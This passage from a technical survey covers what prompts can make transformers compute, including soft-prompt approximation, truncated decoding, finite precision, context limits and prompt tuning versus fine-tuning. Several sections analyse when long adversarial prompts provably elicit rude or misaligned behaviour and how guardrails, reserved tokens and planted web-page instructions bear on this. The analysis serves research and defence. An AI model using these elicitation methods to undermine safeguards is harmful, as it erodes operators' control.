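|---|---|---|
| $f(-1)=1$ | −4, 3, 1 | (12, −8, −11) |
| $f(0)=0$ | 0, 5, 0 | (10, −5, −10) |
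| $f(1)=1$ | 4, 3, 1 | (4, 0, −3) |

For the input $x=-1$, the three prompt vectors get the scores 7, 5 and −1, whose exponentials are about 1,097, 148 and 0.4. The input's own vector is (−1, 1, 0), which gets the score 0 and contributes the value −1. The output is therefore

$$\frac{1097\cdot 1 + 148 \cdot 0 + 0.4 \cdot 1 + 1\cdot(-1)}{1097 + 148 + 0.4 + 1} \approx 0.88$$

With $\tau = 0$, the input's own term would have pulled the output down to 0.68.

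The remaining error comes from the estimator itself. The next table shows its values for two bandwidths, without the input's own term. The results for negative inputs are the same by symmetry.

| $x$ | Target | $h^2 = 1/4$ | $h^2 = 1/8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A narrower kernel improves the estimate at the samples but makes it worse between them, where the output starts to look like a staircase. Reducing the error everywhere requires both a narrower kernel and more samples, and each additional sample requires another prompt vector.

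### Prompt length, vector length and hidden dimension

Hsu and Lai's error bound depends on the smoothness of the target and the dimension of its domain. They assume that $|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\|x-x'\|^r$ for some $r$ between 0 and 1, where $r=1$ is the Lipschitz case. They also assume that the inputs lie on a curved surface of dimension $d$, which may be much smaller than the number of coordinates. With $n$ randomly placed samples, which may contain noise, the mean squared error is at most of order

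$$n^{-2r/(2r+d)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Statisticians know that no method can do better in general from $n$ noisy samples. For $r=1$ and $d=8$, the typical error falls like $n^{-1/10}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many prompt vectors. This is far better than the factor of $10^{114}$ in the bound by Petrov and colleagues, but their bound covers the worst input, whereas this one averages over inputs.

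As accuracy improves, the prompt vectors also get longer, because a narrower kernel needs steeper scores. The table gives Hsu and Lai's limits on the length of each vector, up to constant factors. The hidden dimension $d_h$ is the number of coordinates in a vector.

| Weights | Length of each prompt vector |
|---|---|
| Fixed, suitable weights | $n^{2/(2r+d)}$ |
| Random attention, fixed input and output layers | $n^{2/(2r+d)}/\sqrt{d_h} + 1$ |
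| Everything random | $n^{2/(2r+d)}/d_h + \sqrt{d_h}$ |

With $r = 1$ and $d = 2$, increasing the prompt from 100 to 10,000 vectors multiplies the term $n^{2/(2r+d)}$ by 10. A larger hidden dimension counteracts this growth. When there are more coordinates than equations, many vectors solve the equations, and Hsu and Lai choose the one with the smallest norm. With random weights, extra coordinates allow the solution to be spread across more entries, so its norm can be smaller.

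But a larger hidden dimension also raises the score the input can have with itself, and the shift $\tau$ must offset this. When everything is random, this effect eventually dominates and adds the term $\sqrt{d_h}$. As a result, the vectors in Hsu and Lai's experiments first got shorter and then longer as the hidden dimension increased.

They also tested the approximation on a smooth function defined on an ordinary sphere, with $d_h = 256$. Networks with constructed prompts performed almost exactly like the kernel estimator. When only the attention weights were random, prompts trained by gradient descent did slightly better than the constructed ones as the number of samples grew, so the construction is probably not the most efficient. When every weight was random, the construction still worked, but gradient descent found no useful prompt. The researchers attribute this failure to numerical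 problems caused by very large attention scores.

In another comparison, training the weights without any prompt left the mean squared error at about 1. A single token in a single attention layer can attend only to itself, so the network can compute only a linear function plus a constant, however well it is trained. Adding a random prompt and then training the weights worked very well with the fixed input and output layers. The prompt vectors contained no information about the target, but they gave the token other vectors to attend to.

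### What universality leaves out about training

Hsu and Lai conclude that approximation does not require pretraining. In their construction, the prompt contains all the information about the target, with one sample per vector, and the network only interpolates. If an untrained network can be a universal approximator, then universality doesn't show what a trained model has learned. The same doubt applies to computational universality, given Lewandowski and colleagues' results with untrained networks.

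Training affects which functions have short prompts. Petrov gives the example of "Translate English to Bulgarian", an instruction only a few tokens long. A random network would need a description of the translation function itself, given as samples that cover all the sentences to translate. The approximation theorems don't explain why a few words are enough for a trained model, because their length bounds cover every function in a broad class, and most of those functions have no short description.

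### Fewer vectors with more digits

*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* constructs prompts that encode a neural network instead of samples of the target function. In this construction, smoother functions need fewer prompt vectors. For functions of $d$ variables that are $r$ times differentiable, a prompt length of $O(\epsilon^{-d/(2r)})$ is enough to reach error $\epsilon$. With $d=8$, halving the error multiplies this length by 16 if $r=1$ but only by 2 if $r=4$.

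The paper presents this result as a theoretical justification for several habits of prompt writers, such as using longer and more varied prompts and removing irrelevant text. The connection is loose because the transformer in the proof has weights chosen for the proof and uses ReLU attention instead of softmax. It also feeds its output vectors straight back as inputs instead of converting them into tokens at each generation step.

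The number of prompt vectors can also understate how much information a prompt must contain. The same paper shows that with a special activation function in the first layer, a fixed number of prompt vectors is enough for every level of accuracy. This is possible only because a real number can have infinitely many digits. Describing an arbitrary function more accurately requires more information, so if the number of vectors and their dimension stay fixed, the extra information has to go into their digits.

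Lower bounds on prompt length therefore depend on which values a vector may contain. In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (2025), Hu and colleagues derived a lower bound on the number of soft prompt vectors a transformer needs to memorize data, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*. They also proved that one attention layer and two feed-forward layers are enough for universal approximation. For text prompts, a simple counting argument gives a lower bound on length that holds for every architecture.

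### What survives when the vectors must be tokens

Consider functions on a $d$-dimensional unit cube whose slope is at most $L$. Divide the cube into cells with sides slightly longer than $2\epsilon/L$, and let each cell contain either an upward or a downward spike with slope $L$. Two different functions of this kind differ by more than $2\epsilon$ at the tip of some spike, so no single output function can be within $\epsilon$ of both. Each therefore needs its own prompt. There are about $2^{(L/2\epsilon)^d}$ such functions but only about $|V|^N$ prompts of up to $N$ tokens, so some of the functions need prompts of at least about

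$$N \ge \frac{(L/2\epsilon)^d}{\log_2 |V|}$$

tokens. With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, this is roughly 7,400 tokens for $d=3$ and 2 trillion for $d=8$. The bound applies to any deterministic model, trained or not. It does not apply to a soft prompt with unlimited precision, because a single real number can distinguish infinitely many functions.

The count does not settle whether some model could achieve universality with text. Petrov argues that the results for prefixes can carry over to text. A soft prompt can imitate a prefix if the attention mechanism and position information are suitable, but its length grows with the number of inputs. One can then represent each soft vector with about $m\log_{|V|}(1/\epsilon)$ tokens. For $m=8$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and the same vocabulary, this is about four tokens per vector, up to constant factors.

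The model must also be able to turn such groups of tokens back into the intended vectors, and the single attention head in the proof cannot do this. Hsu and Lai's random layer can't either. Since a vocabulary is finite, the embeddings have a maximum length, and this puts a limit on how steep the layer's output can be. In one dimension, let the scores of the prompt vectors change with $x$ at rates $s_i$, and let $w_i$ be the attention weights. If one ignores the input's own term, the slope of the output is

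$$g'(x) = \sum_i w_i s_i y_i - \Big(\sum_i w_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i w_i y_i\Big)$$

This is the covariance of the rates and the values, so it can't exceed the largest $|s_i|$ times the largest $|y_i|$. No text prompt, however long, can make the layer approximate much steeper functions. Normalization before attention would impose a similar limit on freely chosen vectors, since it gives them all about the same length. Petrov acknowledges that his construction needs vectors of arbitrary length and that normalization in practical models interferes with this.

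The loss of control is easy to see with a vocabulary of two tokens. Suppose one token's embedding represents the sample $f(0)=0$ and the other's represents $f(1)=1$. The random layer has no position information, so a prompt can only choose how many copies of each token to include. With $n_0$ copies of the first and $n_1$ of the second, the output, again without the input's own term, is

$$\frac{n_1\,e^{(2x-1)/2h^2}}{n_0 + n_1\,e^{(2x-1)/2h^2}}$$

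If both tokens appear, this is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Adding copies of one token shifts the curve left or right, but no sequence of these tokens can change its steepness or make it fall. With soft prompts, the same layer can approximate a rising curve, a falling curve or the V shape of $|x|$.

This distinction also matters for safety. Petrov suggests that universality raises doubts about whether anyone can prevent a transformer from behaving undesirably, but cautions that his proof requires weights of a specific form that real models may not have. Hsu and Lai remove that requirement for soft prompts in a one-layer network. They leave open whether their result extends to deeper networks with normalization and residual connections, and their result does not guarantee that an attacker who can only type text could produce the same behaviors.

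The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) describes prompting for discrete functions as unexplored. It overlooks the theorem by Qiu and colleagues, which shows that text prompts can cover all computable functions on binary strings. Petrov's thesis also deals with functions on token sequences, but for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time without attention. If the inputs have a fixed length, a function on token sequences is a finite table, and a prompt can in principle list every entry. This avoids encoding real vectors, but with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a table for two-token inputs already has 4.3 billion entries.

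## What decoding rules, finite precision and limited context change

Most of the theorems so far assume either that every token keeps a positive probability or that the program always picks the most probable one. They also assume exact arithmetic, a context with no maximum length, and one person who writes everything except the input and the model's own output. Deployed systems depart from all of these assumptions, and each departure affects the theorems differently.

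### Sampling rules that drop unlikely tokens

Most systems sample from a shortened list of tokens. The program sets the other tokens to probability zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common rules:

- Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.
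- Min-p sampling keeps every token with at least a fraction $p_{\min}$ of the top token's probability.

Suppose that after a context $x$ the tokens a, b, c and d have probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, and that putting a prompt $u$ in front of $x$ changes these to 5, 2, 3 and 90 percent.

| Rule | Kept after $x$ | P(d) after $x$ | Kept after $u\,x$ | P(d) after $u\,x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
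| None | a, b, c, d | 5% | a, b, c, d | 90% |
| Top-k, $k=2$ | a, b | 0 | a, d | 95% |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | a, b, c | 0 | d | 100% |
| Min-p, $p_{\min}=0.1$ | a, b, c | 0 | d | 100% |

A string gets probability zero if any of its tokens is cut. If the first distribution applied at every step, top-p would keep 81 of the 256 four-token strings, and top-k would keep 16.

Top-p sampling can remove tokens that are not especially rare. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example in which GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after the text "My name". With $p = 0.95$, top-p excludes every next word except "is", including reasonable continuations such as "was".

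Some decoding rules truncate the model's distribution because models give some probability to tokens that no writer would use. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that dropping tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution that the model imitates.

### Eliciting a behavior from a truncated model

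Truncation gives many strings probability zero after a given context, so the weakest sense of reach, nonzero probability, becomes informative again. But which strings have probability zero depends on the context. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) defines the set of permitted tokens as a function of the preceding text, and in the table the prompt $u$ gives token d nonzero probability again under every rule.

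The truncated model no longer follows the mixture formula behind the elicitation theorem, which states that a long enough prompt brings out a persistent bad component. In the earlier mixture of a rude and a polite writer, with each sentence treated as a single token, the unprompted model is rude about 1 percent of the time, so under top-p sampling with $p=0.95$ it never opens with a rude sentence. If the truncated model were a mixture, any component that opens rudely would therefore have weight zero, and by Bayes' rule no evidence could raise that weight. But the truncated model can produce rude sentences again once the prompt contains one.

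| Rude sentences in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude next sentence, full sampling | 1% | 8% | 80% | 90% |
| Top-p, $p = 0.95$ | 0% | 8% | 80% | 90% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Bayes' rule fails for the truncated model because users can type text that the model would never sample. The network still computes its full distribution from that text, and the program truncates only the result.

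Wolf and colleagues remark that their prompts also work under greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, because the whole model converges to the ill-behaved component. This is true if that component always scores −1. Top-p sampling multiplies the probability of each kept token by at most $1/p$, so it multiplies the probability of a sentence of $n$ tokens by at most $p^{-n}$. The quantity $B(s)+1$ is never negative, so its average grows by at most the same factor. The prompter can offset this with more evidence, at a cost of

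$$\frac{n\log(1/p)}{\beta}$$

extra sentences. For sentences of 20 tokens, $p = 0.9$ and $\beta = 5$, that is less than half a sentence. Under greedy decoding, the chosen token has probability at least $1/|V|$, so $|V|$ takes the place of $1/p$. With 50,000 tokens, the guarantee then costs 43 extra sentences, although far fewer may be enough.

The remark can be false for components with a weaker average. Suppose the ill-behaved component writes one polite sentence 40 percent of the time and each of 60 different rude sentences 1 percent of the time, while the well-behaved component always writes the polite one. The ill-behaved component's average score is −0.2. Under greedy decoding, the model writes the polite sentence after every prompt, because no rude sentence is ever more probable. Even when the ill-behaved component has all the weight, the average is +0.36 under top-k sampling with $k=20$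 and −0.11 under top-p sampling with $p=0.9$. So the elicitation theorem still holds under truncation when the behavior is nearly certain in the bad component, but it can fail when the behavior is spread over many unlikely outputs.

Nothing changes for results that already assume greedy decoding, such as those on the universal transformer, the reachable sets measured by prompt search, and the tokens that can never be the greedy choice.

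Measurements on real models show that default decoding settings can strongly restrict outputs. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, treat prompting, temperature and truncation as operations applied to a model in sequence, with prompting first. When they asked Qwen3-4B for a number between −1 and 1, using the recommended settings $k=20$, $p=0.8$ and $T=0.7$, negative numbers had probability zero. When they asked the 2507 version of the same model for a number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation, all 3,000 answers were 1.23e-1. These results are for particular prompts, so they don't show that the model cannot write a negative number.

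### Grammars that remove outputs under every prompt

Developers can also restrict outputs with a fixed grammar. At each step, the decoder masks every token that would break the required format, such as a database query or a list of permitted commands. Unlike top-p sampling, this mask does not depend on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, so no prompt can make an output outside the grammar reachable or controllable. The elicitation theorem therefore fails for any behavior that lies entirely outside the grammar.

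A mask that enforces an output format can leave no token to choose from when decoding also truncates to the most probable tokens. Iturbide and colleagues had GPT-2 write a number of the form 0.5 or 0.123 and kept only the 200 most probable tokens at each step. In about 43 percent of runs, generation failed because the format allowed none of those tokens. The only numbers the system could finish were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and greedy decoding always gave 0.5. They also describe a procedure that backs up from such dead ends and records them so that it can avoid them later. This changes the probabilities but adds no new outputs.

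How much protection a grammar gives depends on which outputs it allows. A format with a field for ordinary text permits any harmful text in that field. Even a model that can answer only yes or no can reveal longer text over many questions, since sixteen truthful answers can identify one token out of 65,536. The yes-or-no format does rule out universality within a single answer, because the universal transformer has to write down its intermediate steps.

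### When probabilities round to zero

Computers store numbers with a limited number of bits, so an exponential can be too small to represent. Programs usually subtract the largest logit from every logit before applying the softmax, which gives the top token an exponential of 1. Another token's exponential becomes exactly zero once its logit is far enough below the largest one. The table below gives the gap required at temperature 1, which follows from the definition of each number format. Some processors save time by treating the smallest numbers, called subnormal, as zero, and the last column gives the gap for those processors.

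| Format | Smallest positive number | Gap that rounds to zero | Gap without subnormal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision, 16 bits | $2^{-24}$ | 17.3 | 9.7 |
| bfloat16, 16 bits | $2^{-133}$ | 92.9 | 87.3 |
| Single precision, 32 bits | $2^{-149}$ | 104.0 | 87.3 |
| Double precision, 64 bits | $2^{-1074}$ | 745.1 | 708.4 |

Both 16-bit formats take up the same memory, but bfloat16 uses more of its bits for the exponent. At a temperature of 0.5, gaps half as large are enough.

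The sampling program can also give some tokens zero probability. Suppose it lays out the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draws a random multiple of $2^{-24}$, a common resolution in single precision. It can pick a token only if one of these multiples falls inside the token's interval. A token with probability $10^{-10}$ would have a $6 \times 10^{-8}$ chance of being picked in about one context in 600 and no chance in the others.

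The random numbers used in sampling come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a seed. With a 32-bit seed and fixed settings, a model can give at most 4.3 billion different answers to one prompt, however long the answers are. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token strings, so the model cannot produce most of them in response to any given prompt.

These effects disprove the claim that every string has positive probability, but they barely affect the elicitation theorem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, rounding in half precision removes at most 0.15 percent of the probability at each step, much less than ordinary top-p sampling removes. The rounding also happens after the model has read the prompt.

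Finite precision has a larger effect on theorems that depend on exact equality or arbitrarily small errors. A final hidden state in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 coordinates. At 16 bits each, there are fewer possible states than prompts of 787 tokens, so at least two such prompts must give the same state. The map from prompts to states is injective for almost all weights in exact arithmetic, but at finite precision it is not injective for any weights once prompts are long enough. Universal approximation by soft prompts also weakens, because the error can no longer shrink without limit. In the single-head construction by Petrov and colleagues, halving the error multiplies the sharpness parameter $\lambda$ by 16. Four halvings multiply it by 65,536, which exceeds the largest number in half precision, 65,504.

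Rounding can even let a prompt produce an output that exact arithmetic rules out. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 stores only multiples of 0.125, so several logits can round to the same value. A token that could never have the highest logit in exact arithmetic may then tie for the highest and be chosen if the program breaks ties in its favor.

### What transformers with fixed precision can compute

The universal transformer of Qiu and colleagues must distinguish attention scores that differ by about $1/I^5$ in a text of $I$ tokens. Numbers just below 1 are about $2^{-24}$ apart in single precision and $2^{-53}$ apart in double precision. The construction could therefore start confusing tape cells after about 30 tokens in single precision and 1,500 in double precision. A different design might work on longer texts, but several results from 2024 to 2026 show that fixed precision restricts every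 transformer of certain types.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these limits. With a constant number of bits of precision and no intermediate tokens, a transformer recognizes only sets of strings in the class AC⁰, which contains problems that fixed-depth circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates can solve. Deciding whether most of the bits in a string are 1 is outside this class. The limit is still AC⁰ if the model can write a number of intermediate tokens logarithmic in the input length. If the precision also grows logarithmically, the limit rises to TC⁰. With logarithmic precision and unlimited intermediate tokens, softmax transformers can simulate every Turing machine.

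In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) consider transformers with fixed precision, softmax attention to earlier tokens only, and no information about positions. They prove that these transformers can recognize exactly the sets of strings definable with "and", "not" and a single operator about order, "at some earlier point". Such a transformer can check whether an a comes before a b, but not whether the number of a's is even.

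An equivalent description uses finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states. The automata in this class never return to a state after leaving it. A prompt only changes which state the automaton is in when it starts reading the input, and the automaton still can't return to a state it has left. So no prompt lets such a transformer recognize strings with an even number of a's in one pass. Across all prompts, an automaton with $M$ states can also make at most $M$ different yes-or-no classifications of its inputs.

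This type of transformer can distinguish only finitely many situations when it chooses the next token, so under greedy decoding it must stop or start repeating itself within a fixed number of tokens. It therefore isn't universal, even when it writes out its steps.

Li and Cotterell tested the theory by training small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and evaluating them on strings of 41 to 500. At least one trained model was always right for every set of strings that the theory permits, but no model was for any other set. The transformers' best accuracy at telling even counts from odd ones was 52 percent, close to guessing, while an LSTM reached 100 percent. Attention weights rounding to zero can't explain the failures, because the strings were too short for that to happen in single precision. The result covers transformers without position information, whereas most language models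 have it.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, reach the opposite conclusion with positions included, provided the context window can grow. Their transformer imitates a Post machine, which stores its data in a queue. At each step, the machine reads and removes the oldest symbol and adds a new one at the end, just as a full context window loses its oldest token whenever the model writes another. Each token contains a symbol from the queue and the machine's current state. Because the queue cycles, the machine can reach all its data without moving backward.

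A transformer with a context window of length proportional to $s(n)$, where $s(n) \ge n$ for inputs of length $n$, can provably solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to $s(n)$. The window doesn't have to grow with the running time, which can be far longer. The simulation is slow, however, and a million steps on a thousand memory cells would take about a billion tokens. Applying the theorem to a universal Turing machine gives another universal transformer, but it uses hardmax attention, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary softmax models.

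Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to calling such results Turing-completeness, because a deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision, whereas a proof that lengthens the window for longer inputs describes a family of models. In Li and Wang's construction, the encoding of relative positions also has to change when the window grows, although an explicit formula gives the new values. The objection is sound for deployed models. A window of $N$ tokens can be filled in at most $|V|^N$ ways, so a greedy model that sees only its latest $N$ tokens must eventually stop or repeat itself. Universality in the strict sense therefore fails, but longer windows and longer prompts still allow more functions.

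The system's computational power then depends heavily on how it handles text that outgrows the window. Cui and colleagues call the program that selects the model's input a context manager. If the context manager replaces old text with a summary of limited length, the whole system has only a constant amount of memory. If it stores the entire string and moves a window along it, as in the universality proofs for trained models, the system has memory proportional to the length of the input. If it can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does.

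### How many behaviors a bounded prompt can select

A limit on prompt length restricts reach even when arithmetic is exact. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has only one continuation, so ten-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 reach at most one in 50,000 of the eleven-token strings. Sampling with 32-bit seeds allows each prompt at most $2^{32}$ continuations, which adds only about as much reach as two more prompt tokens.

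The same count applies to functions. Suppose one prompt must make a deterministic model give the right yes-or-no answer for each of a million inputs. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ ways to label the inputs, and one token selects among 50,000 possibilities, which is about 15.6 bits. To cover every labelling, prompts need at least

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{\log_2 50{,}000} \approx 64{,}000$$

tokens. Allowing mistakes lowers the requirement less than one might expect. If the answers only have to be right for 90 percent of the inputs, a single prompt can serve about $2^{469{,}000}$ labellings, so the bound is still about 34,000 tokens.

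However, nearly all of these labellings have no pattern, and a short prompt such as "answer yes if the number is even" can specify the labels for all million inputs. The count therefore shows that short prompts can't make a model produce every long string or implement every large table, but it can't show that any particular useful behavior is out of reach.

Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context window. Such a window holds about four million bits, so text that fills it can select an arbitrary labelling of at most that many inputs. The limit is much tighter for the universal transformer, because its computation steps take up space in the same window as the program. For a Turing machine with 100 states, one jump across the program can take 2,700 tokens, and fewer than 95 jumps of that length would fill the window.

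A window of this size hardly limits the elicitation theorem. Wolf and colleagues state it for texts of any length but note that one can substitute the context length, and they suggest that limits on prompt length might serve as guardrails. If a sentence has 20 tokens, 256,000 tokens make 12,800 sentences. With $\beta = 5$, that much text could overcome a starting weight of about $e^{-64{,}000}$, while their estimates of this weight for Llama lie between $e^{-18}$ and $e^{-30}$. Even the cruder guarantee that does not require distinguishability needs only 6,000 sentences. A limit would have to be near the seven sentences of the earlier example to matter, and the user could still continue over several messages.

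All these figures assume that a model uses every part of a long context equally well, but the earlier results on long prompts by Arora, Bigelow, Qiao and their colleagues suggest that it doesn't. The counting bounds still hold, because they limit what any model could do. But a real model may need far more text than the bounds require, and a window's advertised length is a poor guide to how much control the text in it gives.

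Some systems also rewrite long contexts. Cui and colleagues note that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have a command that replaces earlier conversation with a summary. A prompt built up over many messages may then lose the sentences it depended on. The theorems don't cover this case, because the summary is neither the user's text nor a simple continuation of it.

### When several parties write the context

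In most deployed systems, the user writes only part of the context. The operator supplies standing instructions, the service adds special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends, and a search tool may insert web pages. In the four-token toy model, if the service reserves token d, users can place only c, and the greedy reachable set shrinks from {a, b} to {b}.

Reserved tokens barely change the counting bounds. Removing 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 reduces the bits per token from 15.61 to 15.58. But reserved tokens can prevent a user from imitating the structure of a conversation. In the Llama 2 experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the sentences of the misaligning prompts ended with a marker that normally closes the user's turn. A service that removed this marker from user messages would block those exact prompts, though not necessarily others with the same effect.

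The elicitation theorem still holds when the model has standing instructions, but the guaranteed prompt gets longer in proportion to the length of those instructions. The result for conversations lets the user outweigh the model's replies, but each message may have to be about $\beta'/\beta$ times as long as the reply before it. An operator could therefore remove the guarantee by limiting message length. If the ratio is 1.5 and replies are four sentences long, the user may need six sentences per message, plus some allowance for chance, so a limit of five would be enough. The user might still succeed under that limit, because $\beta'$ is an upper limit on how much a reply counts against them.

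Universality still holds if the user can supply the whole program and the operator's text does not affect the model's output. The transformer constructed in the proof needs the program at the start of the context, so that particular proof fails if the operator's instructions come first. Results about soft prompts mostly do not apply to outside users, because a text-only service gives them no way to enter vectors. The operator runs the model and can still use soft prompts.

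Retrieved text creates a different problem, since its author may be neither the user nor the operator. Someone who plants instructions on a web page doesn't know which question the user will ask or what other text will surround the page. To succeed every time, one fixed text has to work in all of those contexts. Computing a function similarly requires one prompt that works for every input, whereas controllability allows a different prompt for each context. A proof that each context has some prompt that works therefore doesn't show that any single text works in all of them. Succeeding with only some users is a much weaker requirement, because the text then has to work in only some contexts.

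## Whether prompts can reach everything that fine-tuning can

An operator who wants different behavior from a model can write a prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training its weights further on new examples. A model with weights $\theta$ can compute one function for each allowed prompt $u$, and together these functions make up its reachable set:

$$R_\theta = \{\, x \mapsto f_\theta(u\,x) \;:\; u \text{ is an allowed prompt} \,\}$$

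A prompt selects one function from a trained model's reachable set, while fine-tuning replaces the whole set. The question is whether the reachable set already contains every function that the same network could compute with different weights.

Whether prompts can reach everything that fine-tuning can depends on the model's weights. In the four-token toy model, no prompt makes the model answer a with b and b with a. Different weights could give the hidden state (−1, 1) for c followed by a and (2, −1) for c followed by b, and the prompt c would then produce this swap. The universal transformer of Qiu and colleagues executes any program in its prompt, so with unlimited context, fine-tuning could not add any computable function. Trained models lie between these two cases.

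### Two examples that no soft prompt can fit

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved one positive and one negative theorem about what soft prompts can do. The positive theorem covers functions from sequences of $m$ vectors to sequences of $m$ vectors, with all coordinates between 0 and 1 and steepness at most $L$. For every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a single transformer and a prompt length such that, for each of these functions, some soft prompt of that length makes the transformer approximate the function with an average error of at most $\epsilon$ over all inputs.

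The proof rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves finitely many functions. Suppose the inputs and outputs are pairs of numbers and the grid has a spacing of 0.1. This gives 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and therefore $100^{100} = 10^{200}$ functions. A prompt of 200 numbers on the same grid also has $10^{200}$ possible values, enough to give every function its own prompt. The proof then constructs a network that assigns a distinct number to every combination of prompt and input, and converts that number into the right output. The weights store all the answers in advance, and the prompt only selects which function's answers to use. The number of layers grows with the number of combinations, which is $10^{202}$ here. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that universality proofs of this kind use weights designed for prompt tuning, and studies arbitrary transformers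 instead.

The negative theorem covers a single transformer layer whose weights were not specially designed. The layer has one attention head followed by an MLP, with residual connections but no normalization. Wang and colleagues construct two inputs that end in the same vector, $X_1 = (x_1, x_0)$ and $X_2 = (x_2, x_0)$, and choose a target output for each at the last position. No single soft prompt of any length makes the layer produce both targets.

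The proof relies on the shared vector $x_0$. Let $r_i$ be the attention output at the last position when the input is $X_i$ and there is no prompt. Let $p$ be the output that position would get if it attended only to the prompt. Since both inputs end in $x_0$, they have the same query there, so $p$ is the same for both. With the prompt in place, the attention output is

$$\lambda_i\, r_i + (1-\lambda_i)\, p$$

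where $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, is the share of attention that stays on the input. Let $a_i$ be the attention output from which the MLP would produce the target for $X_i$. The prompt must then satisfy $a_i = \lambda_i r_i + (1-\lambda_i)p$ for both inputs.

The researchers choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ so that $r_1$ and $r_2$ are orthogonal to each other and to both $a_1$ and $a_2$. They derive the contradiction from the geometry of cones, but inner products with $r_1$ give it more quickly. For $X_1$, the inner product of the equation with $r_1$ is

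$$0 = \lambda_1 \|r_1\|^2 + (1-\lambda_1)\, p\cdot r_1$$

so $p \cdot r_1$ must be negative. For $X_2$ it is $0 = (1-\lambda_2)\,p \cdot r_1$, so $p\cdot r_1$ must be zero. The length of the prompt never enters the argument.

The theorem assumes that the query, key and value matrices have full rank, that the MLP can produce both targets, and that the layer's attention step gives different results for the two inputs. It also requires enough dimensions for the orthogonal vectors. Four are enough if the MLP never maps two vectors to the same output. Otherwise, several vectors may serve as $a_i$, and the number of dimensions must be at least two more than the dimension of the span of all these candidates.

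For either input alone, some soft prompt works, because enough copies of one suitable vector can move the attention output to the required point. The theorem rules out a single prompt that works for both. Fine-tuning can handle both inputs because the MLP receives a different vector for each and, with enough hidden neurons, can learn to map each vector to its own target.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this on three such datasets with ten-dimensional vectors. Lengthening the prompt beyond a certain point did not reduce the error further. Fine-tuning the MLP brought the error almost to zero, and so did LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters by adding to a weight matrix the product of two much thinner ones, here of width 2.

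The negative theorem is consistent with Hsu and Lai's proof that soft prompts make a random attention layer a universal approximator. Their input is a single vector, so different inputs have different queries, and a prompt can affect each one differently. The positive theorem of Wang and colleagues allows longer inputs, but it uses a very deep network whose earlier layers can mix $x_1$ or $x_2$ into the last position before the network looks up the answer. The researchers leave open whether their negative construction extends to several layers.

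### How many parameters each method needs

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on prompt length for a single layer. For any $n$ smaller than the vector dimension $d$, there is a set of $n$ examples that the layer needs at least $n$ prompt vectors, or $nd$ parameters, to fit. A LoRA update with about $(4n+1)d$ parameters is enough to fit $n$ examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why prompt tuning often does worse than LoRA with the same number of parameters. But the bounds don't show that LoRA needs fewer parameters, because the number that suffices for LoRA is about four times the minimum for a prompt.

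For deeper networks, the paper gives a condition that severely restricts prompting. If any change in the input to an attention block or MLP always produces a smaller change in that block's output, the residual connections make the network one-to-one. A prompt then cannot make two different inputs produce the same output vectors, which rules out many simple functions. The bound on how strongly attention responds to changes in its input grows with the norm of the prompt vectors, so prompts with large norms can violate the condition. When LLaMA 7B was prompt-tuned on a textual entailment task and on English–French translation, the norm of the prompt increased as the error fell. This fits the theory, but prompts might also grow during training for other reasons.

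### A prefix cannot change relative attention

The same decomposition of attention explains a more general limit. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied prefix-tuning, in which the prompter also chooses vectors at every later attention layer. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position $i$ gives to content position $j$ without a prefix. A prefix vector $s$ adds one term to the softmax denominator and leaves all the other exponentials unchanged. If the prefix receives a share $A_{i0}$, the new shares are

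$$A'_{ij} = (1-A_{i0})\,A_{ij}$$

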